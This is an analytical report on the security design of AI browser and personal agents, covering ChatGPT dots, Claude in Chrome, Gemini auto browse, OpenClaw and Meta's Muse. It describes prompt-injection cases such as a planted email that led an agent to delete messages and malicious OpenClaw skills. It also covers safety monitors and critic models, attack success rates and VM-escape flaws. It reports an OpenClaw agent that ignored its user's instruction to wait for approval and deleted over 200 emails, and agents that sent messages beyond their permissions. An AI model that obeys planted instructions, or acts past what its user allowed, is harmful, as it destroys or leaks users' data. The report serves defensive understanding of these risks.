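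OpenAI said it was building on what it had learned from Atlas to offer a more capable browser inside ChatGPT. iClarified's *OpenAI Plans Desktop 'Superapp' to Combine ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026) cites a March report in The Wall Street Journal that gave a more practical reason. Executives had found that separate products stretched the engineering teams too thin, and applications chief Fidji Simo wrote in a memo that this was slowing development. OpenAI did not cite prompt injection, which is unlikely to have been an unstated reason because the replacement can do more than Atlas could. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and account sign-ins among the improvements, and OpenAI had barred the agent in Atlas from downloading anything.

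The closure also made browser memories harder to delete. In Atlas, people could delete these memories by deleting the browsing history they were based on. The closure notice explained how to save bookmarks, tabs and cookies but did not mention browser memories. After the closure, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warned that deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete the memories, and that people should not assume uninstalling Atlas does either. It refers questions about Atlas data to an online privacy portal or customer support, and gives no date by which OpenAI will delete the memories itself. Anyone who had not deleted them before the closure now has to make a request.

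### Dots

On September 29, 2026, seven weeks after closing Atlas, OpenAI launched dots, described in its *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on the user's laptop. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

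A dot can look for useful things to do without being asked. While it looks, its connections to the user's apps are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything. This limit is sensible, but the dot might still read planted text and carry it into later work. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automated check called auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. Watch Mode in Atlas was meant to keep a person looking at the screen. A dot is useful largely because nobody has to watch it, so automated checks now provide much of the supervision.

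Dots also have access that the agent in Atlas lacked. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since December 2, dots have been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins once the user approves. If the user has connected the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says the model does not receive the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover a lot of later activity. OpenAI again says that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. According to the terms tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms make users liable for the transactions their dots carry out.

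On the same day, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to all eligible plans in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, as *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced. OpenAI had also changed the default for large organizations. Enterprise customers could use Atlas only if their administrator enabled it, but since November 18 they have had dots unless their administrator opts out. Business customers often get more cautious defaults than consumers, but OpenAI dropped this one after a preview that gave administrators time to refuse. Competition may have contributed, since Meta had released a rival agent three weeks before dots. OpenAI may also have trusted its new checks more than the old ones.

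Atlas kept its browser memories separate from ChatGPT's memories, and its agent could not use ChatGPT's memories at all. A dot, by contrast, "starts with context from ChatGPT memory" and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. This makes it more helpful from the first day, but it also means that something a person told ChatGPT a year ago, for an unrelated reason, may now be available to software that can send email and sign in to websites.

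Deleting that information takes more work than it did in Atlas, where clearing the browsing history also removed the memories drawn from it. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Atlas's page summaries had a seven-day limit, but the two periods cover different kinds of data, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI became less careful. A user who wants to remove a medical appointment from a dot's memory may have to delete it from a chat, a calendar and an email account, and the dot may read it again from any copy they miss.

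## Gemini in Chrome and Claude for Chrome: staged releases

OpenAI gave most paying Atlas users a browser agent the day Atlas launched, while Anthropic and Google released theirs more slowly. Anthropic began with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and didn't declare its agent ready for every paid plan until 2026. Google's agent went on sale in January 2026 and is still available only to subscribers in the United States and India. A staged release protects people if the company fixes problems between stages. It also helps the company sell expensive subscriptions and ration computing power, so a slow release doesn't prove that the company was being careful.

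### From 1,000 testers to every paid plan

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is an extension that lets its Claude model read, click and type in a person's own browser, using the accounts they are already signed in to. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to Max, then its most expensive plan for individuals, to test the extension. It wanted testers whose browsers weren't set up for safety-critical or sensitive work. It also blocked the agent from some high-risk categories of site, such as financial services, adult content and pirated content.

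Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, using an optional "autonomous mode" that asked for few approvals. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that looked like it came from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them without checking. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people can't see.

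In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a wider release and said it wanted to get much closer to zero first. Pilot users who kept the default settings had more confirmation prompts than the tests did, so their risk was probably lower than in the tests if they read the prompts.

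Anthropic published new figures as it widened access, but it also changed the tests, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Stage | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version of Claude | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Beta for all Max subscribers, November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per test environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
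| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, using November 2025 safeguards |
| General release, 2026 | Same as above | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The automated attacker in the November test combined and adapted techniques known to work. Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. It also tested an older model, Sonnet 4, and found that 10.7% of attacks succeeded with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Three months of work had removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks on the same model. This is evidence that delay can be useful even if nobody knows how to stop prompt injection. But Anthropic might not have made the same progress without the pilot, since it had said that internal testing couldn't reproduce the way people browse.

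With the best safeguards available in November, Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks on the old test and 16.7% on the 2026 test, which used better attacks. Anthropic had also changed the grading and let the model reason for longer, so the better attacks may not account for the whole difference. Still, a Max subscriber who relied on the 1.4% figure probably overestimated their safety against a skilled attacker.

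The latest safeguards did much better on the harder test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and that 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios the company considers low-severity. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but on a test built from known attack techniques. A result of zero is stronger evidence when the test is larger, but even if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

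### What a 1% success rate means

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk". Suppose an attacker can try repeatedly, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance after 100 attempts is about 8%.

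Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that rejects a planted sentence once will probably reject it again, so repeating the sentence should succeed less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than it predicts.

The expected number of successful attacks is easier to calculate for a company with many users. If a million users each encounter one attack and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number is 10,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't independent, though, the results could be very uneven. For example, one attack in a hundred might work against every user until the company blocks it, while the rest always fail.

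These rates apply only when an agent encounters an attack. Most web pages don't contain one, so a 1% rate does not mean that one task in a hundred ends in theft.

### Fewer approvals and fewer blocked sites

Anthropic relaxed some of its restrictions as the attack rates fell. Autonomous mode was experimental in the 2025 pilot, but at the general release Anthropic made automatic approval the default in the extension's main side panel. A separate classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

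This change has a reasonable security argument, since fewer prompts should mean less approval fatigue. It also makes the product more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell. Users can also choose a mode called "Skip all approvals", which turns off the prompts and, according to Anthropic, runs no automatic checks on the agent's actions.

Anthropic also stopped blocking financial sites, and the agent now asks permission before opening them, but the company still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. In the release announcement, Anthropic promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals. On its safety page, it advises against accessing work accounts that contain sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards do. Business administrators can limit the agent to approved sites, and the extension is off by default in organizations that have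 enabled Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

### Chrome's second model and lists of sites

Google described its defenses seven weeks before it began selling its agent, auto browse. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that a model reading untrusted pages is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the first model's decisions.

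If a user asks for a hotel room, the first model reads the hotel's page and proposes an action, such as clicking "Reserve". The critic receives a description of that action but not the page itself, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. It approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. If planted text causes the first model to propose forwarding the user's email, the critic should reject the action because it is unrelated to booking a room. But the critic also has less information, and it would probably approve a harmful action that looked like part of the task, such as booking an overpriced room.

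The second defense, Agent Origin Sets, adapts the same-origin policy to agents. For each task, Chrome is supposed to keep one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component that doesn't see web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including unrelated advertisements in a permitted page. It also restricts the web addresses the model writes to known, public ones, because an agent could leak private data by putting it in an address.

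Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker said it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the agent, and that Google would adjust the system to reduce "unnecessary friction" while improving security. In early 2026, University of Washington researchers still found the conditions for cross-site theft in Chrome.

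Ordinary code, rather than the model's judgment, triggers some of Chrome's confirmation prompts. It checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and prompts the user before the agent visits one, so planted text can't prevent the prompt. Google promises less for purchases and messages, saying only that the agent "will try to pause".

Another classifier scans each page for planted instructions. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing how to breach the agent's security boundaries. It also runs automated attacks and uses their success rate to judge engineering changes. Parker doesn't give that rate, so customers can't compare it with Anthropic's figures.

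### Which countries and subscribers got Gemini

Google released the assistant, which answers questions about pages, much more widely than the agent. According to Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Coming to India, New Zealand and Canada*, the assistant reached American desktop users in September 2025, iPhone users that December, and India, New Zealand and Canada in March 2026. The next large expansion, in June, covered Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, according to Dent (2026) in *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*. British desktop users got it in July, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*.

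Google released auto browse on January 28, 2026 (9to5Google, 2026), at first only to US subscribers to its two most expensive AI plans, Pro and Ultra. In August, Gemini in Chrome reached Android users across the US, and the same subscribers could use auto browse on their Android phones (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Auto browse came to desktop users in India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*).

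On December 3, 2026, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan, but again only in the United States and India. Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Google product executive Jacob Bank announced the expansion with an example of the agent filling in a school lottery form of more than ten pages, and he didn't tie the expansion to any security result. Anthropic, by contrast, had said that attack rates had to fall before it would widen access, and it published figures to support its expansions.

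### The data terms

On August 28, 2025, two days after announcing the Claude for Chrome pilot, Anthropic began introducing terms that allowed it to train models on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless the user refused. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded this as a change from opt-in to opt-out. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to accept or refuse training by October 8 to keep using Claude.

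Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would improve its models' skills and help it detect scams and abuse. It would keep the data for five years if a user allowed training and for 30 days if they refused. Business customers were exempt. The new terms applied to the pilot's 1,000 testers because they all had Max accounts, but the pilot is very unlikely to have been the reason for a change that covered every consumer account.

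Anthropic may train on data collected through Claude for Chrome, but it excludes raw content from connectors. Suppose a user who allows training asks Claude about an email from their doctor. If Claude gets the email through a Gmail connector, Anthropic won't train on the raw message unless the user copies it into the chat. If Claude opens Gmail in the browser, it takes screenshots that become part of the conversation, so Anthropic may train on what they show, even though most people would think of the two methods as doing the same thing.

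Google's terms instead make it hard to tell how much of a page could end up in training. *Google begins rolling out Chrome's "Auto Browse" AI agent today* reports that, at launch, a Google spokesperson declined to give specifics about whether the company would train on pages that auto browse handled. Google can train on stored activity when Keep activity is on, but according to its October 2026 privacy notice, it logs page content only "temporarily" and leaves it out of that activity. Even with Keep activity off, Google can still turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

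### Why they went slowly

Google had more to lose than Perplexity or OpenAI because Chrome has billions of users. If a well-publicized theft drove away 1% of them, Google would lose tens of millions of users and many of their searches. Google also loses less by waiting, because its users already have Chrome and seldom change browsers. By the reasoning in the first section, both factors make delay more likely to be profitable, so commercial interest alone may explain Google's caution.

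Anthropic had no browser to protect, but a scandal involving a consumer extension could have damaged its reputation for safety and its relationships with business customers who cared about security. It also felt some pressure to act. When it announced the pilot, it said that rival browser agents were already emerging and that this made its work on the safety problems "especially urgent".

Subscription revenue is a less convincing explanation for careful data practices. Anthropic had no advertising business, but it still made training on its subscribers' chats the default. In the same week, it was cautious about its agent and much less cautious about data. The difference makes commercial sense, because a hijacked agent can cause an immediate scandal, while few people will notice that a company has kept a chat for five years.

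Limited computing capacity is a better fit for the order in which subscribers got access. An agent runs a model many times to finish one task, and safety checks add to the computation. Google limits how many tasks people can run each day, and Anthropic says automatic approval uses more of a subscriber's allowance because of the extra checking. While the extension was in beta, Anthropic limited subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan to Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the November test, 2.4% of attacks succeeded against Haiku with the new safeguards, compared with 1.4% against Opus 4.5, so people who paid less got somewhat weaker protection.

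Both companies started with subscribers on expensive plans and then moved to cheaper ones. That suggests capacity or revenue influenced the order, since a company thinking only about security might have chosen its first users for their expertise, whatever they paid. Anthropic did also screen for people with less sensitive setups. Google hasn't said why auto browse reached India before Britain or Canada, but local law, language or the number of potential subscribers might explain it.

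Critics can fairly reply that both companies released products with a weakness they knew about. The makers may have missed the flaw that BragJack exploited, but both knew about prompt injection. Anthropic's own tests had shown that about one attack in nine succeeded when the pilot began. Google still calls auto browse "experimental" and says the user's own monitoring is the most important protection, which is a lot to expect of people who pay for software to do their chores.

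Anthropic has the better defense, because it told its testers the failure rate, kept their number small and improved the safeguards before letting more people in. The testers could decide whether to accept the risk, but people whose private messages were in a tester's inbox had no such choice.

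## OpenClaw: weak defaults without a company selling the product

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all hope to earn money from their agents. OpenClaw is free for anyone to download, copy and modify, and when it became popular in January 2026 no company was selling it. If OpenClaw also had weak defaults, profit can't be the whole explanation for them.

### An agent on the user's own computer

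Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on January 30, 2026.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. A background program called the gateway connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to a language model the user chooses. When the user texts "clear out my inbox" from a phone, the model decides on the steps and OpenClaw carries them out. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that a typical installation lets the agent run system commands, read and write files, and send data over the internet by default. OpenAI, by contrast, barred the agent in its Atlas browser from running code there or opening files on the computer.

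The project collected more than 85,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). By early March it had 1.75 million downloads a week, according to the Openclaw Newsletter, though that overstates the number of users because updates and automated systems also count as downloads. One of the project's maintainers had warned that it was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. The newsletter issue with the download figure also mentioned a popular video on installing it without any coding knowledge.

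### Gateways that strangers could reach

SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other firms' security, found 40,214 OpenClaw gateways that outsiders could reach, at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% as vulnerable in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* and warned that attackers could run their own commands on many of the machines. Infosecurity Magazine puts the share at 63%, perhaps because SecurityScorecard kept updating its figures or counted more kinds of flaw.

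*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites a later count of more than 500,000 exposed instances in late March. More than 15,000 of those, or about 3%, were vulnerable to a known attack of this kind. The counts probably used different methods, so the fall from 35% only weakly suggests that newer users had safer versions. An attacker may also still need a password or an exploitable flaw to hijack an exposed gateway.

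It is unclear whether the default setting caused the exposure. Techzine and Bitdefender both report that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network unless the user changed this. But an early copy of the setup guide, in the OpenClaw Book, gives the quick-start default as a gateway that accepts connections only from the same computer. Both accounts could be true if different ways of installing OpenClaw had different defaults. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to cloud servers, mistakes in setting up Docker (a tool for running software in containers) and users who opened the gateway on purpose. Accepting connections from any network can be harmless behind a home router, which normally blocks outside connections, but dangerous on a rented server, which often has a public address.

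The version released on January 29 fixed the flaws that SecurityScorecard looked for, but most of the exposed copies were running older versions, according to Techzine. Chrome avoids this problem by updating extensions automatically, though automatic updates can carry their own dangers.

### Skills written by strangers

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders containing plain-language instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts for it to run. OpenClaw puts the instructions directly into the text that the model reads, so a malicious skill is a kind of prompt injection that the user installs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that skills ran with the user's privileges, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area for untrusted software) and no check that the files were genuine.

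*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that ClawHub, the project's public registry of skills, had no automated scanning at first. Browser extension stores had a similar weakness years earlier, but extensions mostly stay inside the browser, while a malicious skill could take saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other computers.

In February 2026 the security firm Koi reported 341 malicious skills, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) puts the number at 335 and reports that ClawHub hosted more than 5,700 skills. If its two figures date from about the same time, roughly one skill in 17 was malicious. Many of the malicious skills had professional documentation and harmless-sounding names.

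OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check published skills and rescan them daily, but said this was "not a silver bullet". Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, later tested three scanners whose results appeared on ClawHub. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts and marked the ones that a person should examine more closely. The best scanner, which used a language model, flagged 61% of the marked skills, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers had marked about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged. A marked skill was not necessarily malicious. The sample came from just 276 older skills with complete records, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

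ClawHub had grown to 65,175 skills by June, almost double the number in March, and 78% had no stars or comments. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them all. A project with no revenue can't easily pay for that, so a lack of money probably made security worse in this case. Google, however, had plenty of money and still left most early Chrome extensions to an automated check.

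### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, spent weeks trying OpenClaw on a small test inbox before connecting it to her main one in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

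In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and that the instruction had worked in the test but the real inbox was too large for it. The likely cause was compaction. When a task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the agent replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can omit an instruction like "don't do anything until I tell you to". The account rests on Yue's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's more cautious wording is that the agent "tried to delete" emails.

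No attacker was involved, and the fix doesn't require solving prompt injection. Yue's safeguard existed only as text in the conversation, but ordinary code can block deletions until the user clicks a button. Chrome's code similarly requires the user's approval before its agent visits a bank's website.

Users' reports also point to problems with access. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in such reports by type. Access failures, including permissive defaults and agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3%, while injection of all kinds made up 16.7%. One person connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram. People who report problems are not a random sample, and a theft by prompt injection is harder to notice than an unwanted message. Still, many of OpenClaw's problems were of kinds engineers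 already knew how to prevent.

### Five days of a safer default

The project fixed bugs quickly. jcmunera, a security blogger who had harshly criticized OpenClaw, counted more than 40 vulnerabilities fixed within sixteen days in February. OpenClaw also recruited Jamieson O'Reilly, a researcher who had demonstrated problems with it, as a security adviser.

On March 3, OpenClaw reduced the tools that new local installations had by default. They had previously started with a broad set, but under version 2026.3.2 they got the "messaging" set unless the user chose otherwise, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.2*. With this set, the agent could hold conversations and send messages but could not run commands or open files.

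Users complained almost immediately. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026) quotes people calling the agent "dumb now" and "just chatting", and cites two bug reports from users whose agents could no longer read files. CoClaw, a community site, may have exaggerated the anger, since the same article discusses how well the story might attract search traffic. The bug reports are stronger evidence, and the project responded to the problem they described.

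By March 8, version 2026.3.7 had changed the default to "coding", which restored the file and command tools for new users. OpenClaw's change log lists the change under "Fixes" and credits an outside contributor's account. OpenClaw's Mac setup guide, *Onboarding (macOS App)*, presented the new default as a compromise that kept these tools "without forcing the unrestricted full profile".

The compromise didn't last either. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)* said that Quick start, the simplest way to set up the agent, gives it "full access". Users have to choose the custom setup to pick a different access mode. The older setup wizard also turns on the "full" set of tools unless the user has chosen another, although separate permissions govern which commands can run. According to OpenClaw's August description of the software, tools run directly on the user's computer unless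 the user sets up a sandbox.

Other defaults are now fairly strict. The older wizard's quick setup accepts connections only from the same computer and creates an access token even for those. It also limits Telegram and WhatsApp to approved senders. Since late March, OpenClaw has also blocked skill and plugin installations by default when its scanner finds dangerous code, according to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*. These protections barely inconvenience most users. By contrast, the March 3 default, which stopped the agent from doing the work people had installed it for, lasted five days at most.

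Stricter defaults were technically possible, since ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two related open-source agents very similar to OpenClaw, have them. OpenClaw includes the ClawHub connection from the start, while the other two make users install it themselves. ZeroClaw also restricts which commands can send data out.

### Warnings from governments

Belgium's cybersecurity agency warned of critical vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and stressed that the agent had access to login data and all system files, according to Techzine. In March, Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw, citing leaks and unauthorized deletion of data. Several Chinese local governments were also offering support to businesses built around it. Because there was no seller to fine, the authorities mostly had to influence the people installing the software.

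### OpenAI and Nvidia get involved

On February 14, 2026, less than three months after publishing the first version, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. A nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over the project with financial and technical support from OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy, and Nvidia released a free security layer for the software, according to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *OpenClaw Threat*. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw.

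Some of this money went into security. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI program and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One recurring problem was that a long-running task could keep using access the user had withdrawn. By September, OpenClaw had fixed everything that needed action.

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of OpenClaw's security. OpenClaw says in a blog post that of 109 reports labeled critical, it closed 95 as invalid, many because they described the agent doing what its owner had told it to do. The project has an interest in dismissing reports, but popular software does attract many weak ones, and running commands is one of the agent's intended functions.

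OpenAI does not seem to have bought the default position in OpenClaw. Setup asks users to choose a model provider and never switches to another automatically if that one fails. The project is still active, with a major version in August and another release in October, but the boom had passed by summer. Xiong and Zhang report that programmers made 16,832 changes to the main code in May and 7,124 in June.

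### Convenience or ambition

The simplest explanation is that people who like powerful tools build and choose powerful defaults, whether or not anyone is paid. OpenClaw began as an experiment on Steinberger's Mac and had broad access before OpenAI was involved. When the project later reduced that access, users demanded it back. By then OpenAI was supporting the project, so the reversal in March is not a perfect example of volunteers acting alone. But the complaints came from users, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI asked for the change.

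A rival reading is that Steinberger was competing for attention, which can lead to a job, investment or influence, and in his case led to a job at OpenAI. Anderson's argument for shipping early requires only that the first popular product gets a lasting reward, which need not come from sales. But the job is weak evidence of Steinberger's motive, because very few hobby projects attract OpenAI's interest and he could hardly have counted on it in November. This reading also explains little about the hundreds of other contributors, most of whom couldn't expect a similar offer.

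The two readings share a cause. A maker who bears few of the losses has little reason to delay, even if he is neither greedy nor ambitious. OpenClaw's license disclaims liability, so Steinberger bore almost none of the losses apart from harm to his reputation. For him, the burden of even a few weekends of unpaid security work would probably have outweighed the benefit.

Having a reputation and paying customers to protect can make a seller more careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had both, and all three gave their browser agents tighter limits than OpenClaw had. Demand for convenience is therefore enough to produce weak security defaults even without a company selling the product, and a company's commercial interests can either weaken or strengthen security.

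Demand explains much less about data terms. Users pushed hard for an agent that could open their files, but nobody seems to have asked OpenClaw to keep their chats for training. Users don't have to give the project a copy of their messages, and quick start doesn't record their consent to usage reporting. Their messages do go to whichever company runs their chosen model, unless they run one themselves.

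## Meta's Muse: security design, release date and permissions

Meta modeled its consumer agent, Muse, on OpenClaw, according to Katie Paul of Reuters. People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. It can read email, fill in forms, negotiate with a buyer and pay for things. Meta released it in the United States on September 8, 2026, and promoted it heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. By mid-November, Muse had more than 10 million downloads, according to Paul's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

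Haste alone is a poor explanation for the problems that followed Muse's release. Meta had reasons to hurry, since it was spending enormous sums on AI and rivals were building similar agents. But it postponed the release for months and gave Muse much stronger protections than OpenClaw had.

### Five months of extra work

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company put off Muse's release in April 2026 to make it more secure. He said the extra work allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before its public release. This is Meta's own account, and the early version may have had other problems that would have delayed it anyway. Still, a company that cared only about being first would probably have released it in the spring.

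The published design also suggests that Meta spent the time on real security work. Tarek Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's staff had been using the agent since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended in their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha's team therefore assumed that the agent would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes control it, and tried to limit the damage it could do.

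Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, in Meta's cloud. Many virtual machines can share one physical server without reading each other's data. Within the machine, the agent can browse, write code and save files in a closed-off area, while the safety checks and more sensitive data are kept outside it. An agent with full administrator rights inside that area has only an ordinary user's rights outside, so if text planted by an attacker took over the agent, it would not necessarily take over the software that supervises it. In the OpenClaw case, by contrast, Summer Yue's only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation the agent was summarizing.

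A separate program called Sentinel controls Muse's connection to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The Frontier Model Forum's cautious rule would have denied Muse one of three things: private data, untrusted content or outside communication. Meta instead has Sentinel check the outside communication.

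Meta also offers up to $300,000 to people who report security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Google offers up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Maximum rewards are a rough measure, since most reports earn less, but Meta would have to pay out a lot of money if its agent were as easy to hijack as the early version of Comet.

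### How Muse buys something

When a user asks Muse in WhatsApp to find running shoes for under $100, the request goes to the user's virtual machine, where Muse plans the steps. The machine sends some data to Meta's language model, and separate models and classifiers inspect the requests and answers for signs of prompt injection and other threats.

Muse then opens a browser on the virtual machine and looks through some shops. If a page contains planted instructions to send the user's email to a stranger, the main model may follow them, but the email can't leave the machine unless Sentinel lets it through.

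If the shop requires an account, Muse can sign in without seeing the password. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the agent handles a token in place of the password, which stays in encrypted storage. An attacker who took over the agent could perhaps misuse the signed-in account but couldn't copy the password and use it elsewhere.

Before paying, Muse has to ask the user in the chat to approve the purchase. It can then pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link handles payments directly at more than a million businesses and can create a virtual card for shops that don't support it, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). The card works only once, so a dishonest shop can't charge it again. The user can check the purchase in Muse's log of its past and planned actions.

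Some purchases take a different route. Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, reports that an outside inspection of Muse's code found three checkout methods, including one designed for Shopify stores.

These steps protect the user's card and password much better than they prevent bad purchases. If Muse picks the wrong size or an overpriced pair, the transaction looks legitimate to Sentinel, and the user must catch the mistake in the confirmation prompt. Meta advertises Link's free coverage for lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns. But Rijo found that Link's help page gave the limits in British pounds, including £250 for free returns, even though Muse was available only in the United States. American buyers would have had trouble telling how much the coverage was worth.

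### The rush to fix the virtual machines

The virtual machines protect users only if an agent can't get out of them. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that on August 27, 12 days before the release, Meta's engineers began an urgent effort to fix flaws that could have let an agent escape. At least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The problem was serious enough to reach chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it.

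Some of the flaws were in widely used Linux software, and at least one was related to a weakness made public in July, so Meta had not created all of them. But an anonymous source at the company told Koebler that managers wanted quick fixes that wouldn't delay Muse. The source called the results "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

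One unhappy employee may not be representative, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major product launch is not unusual. But three Meta executives confirmed the rush in an internal post, writing that the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", which suggests that some of it continued after the release. Meta may therefore have hurried in August despite its patience in April. A second delay would probably have been harder to accept after a five-month wait.

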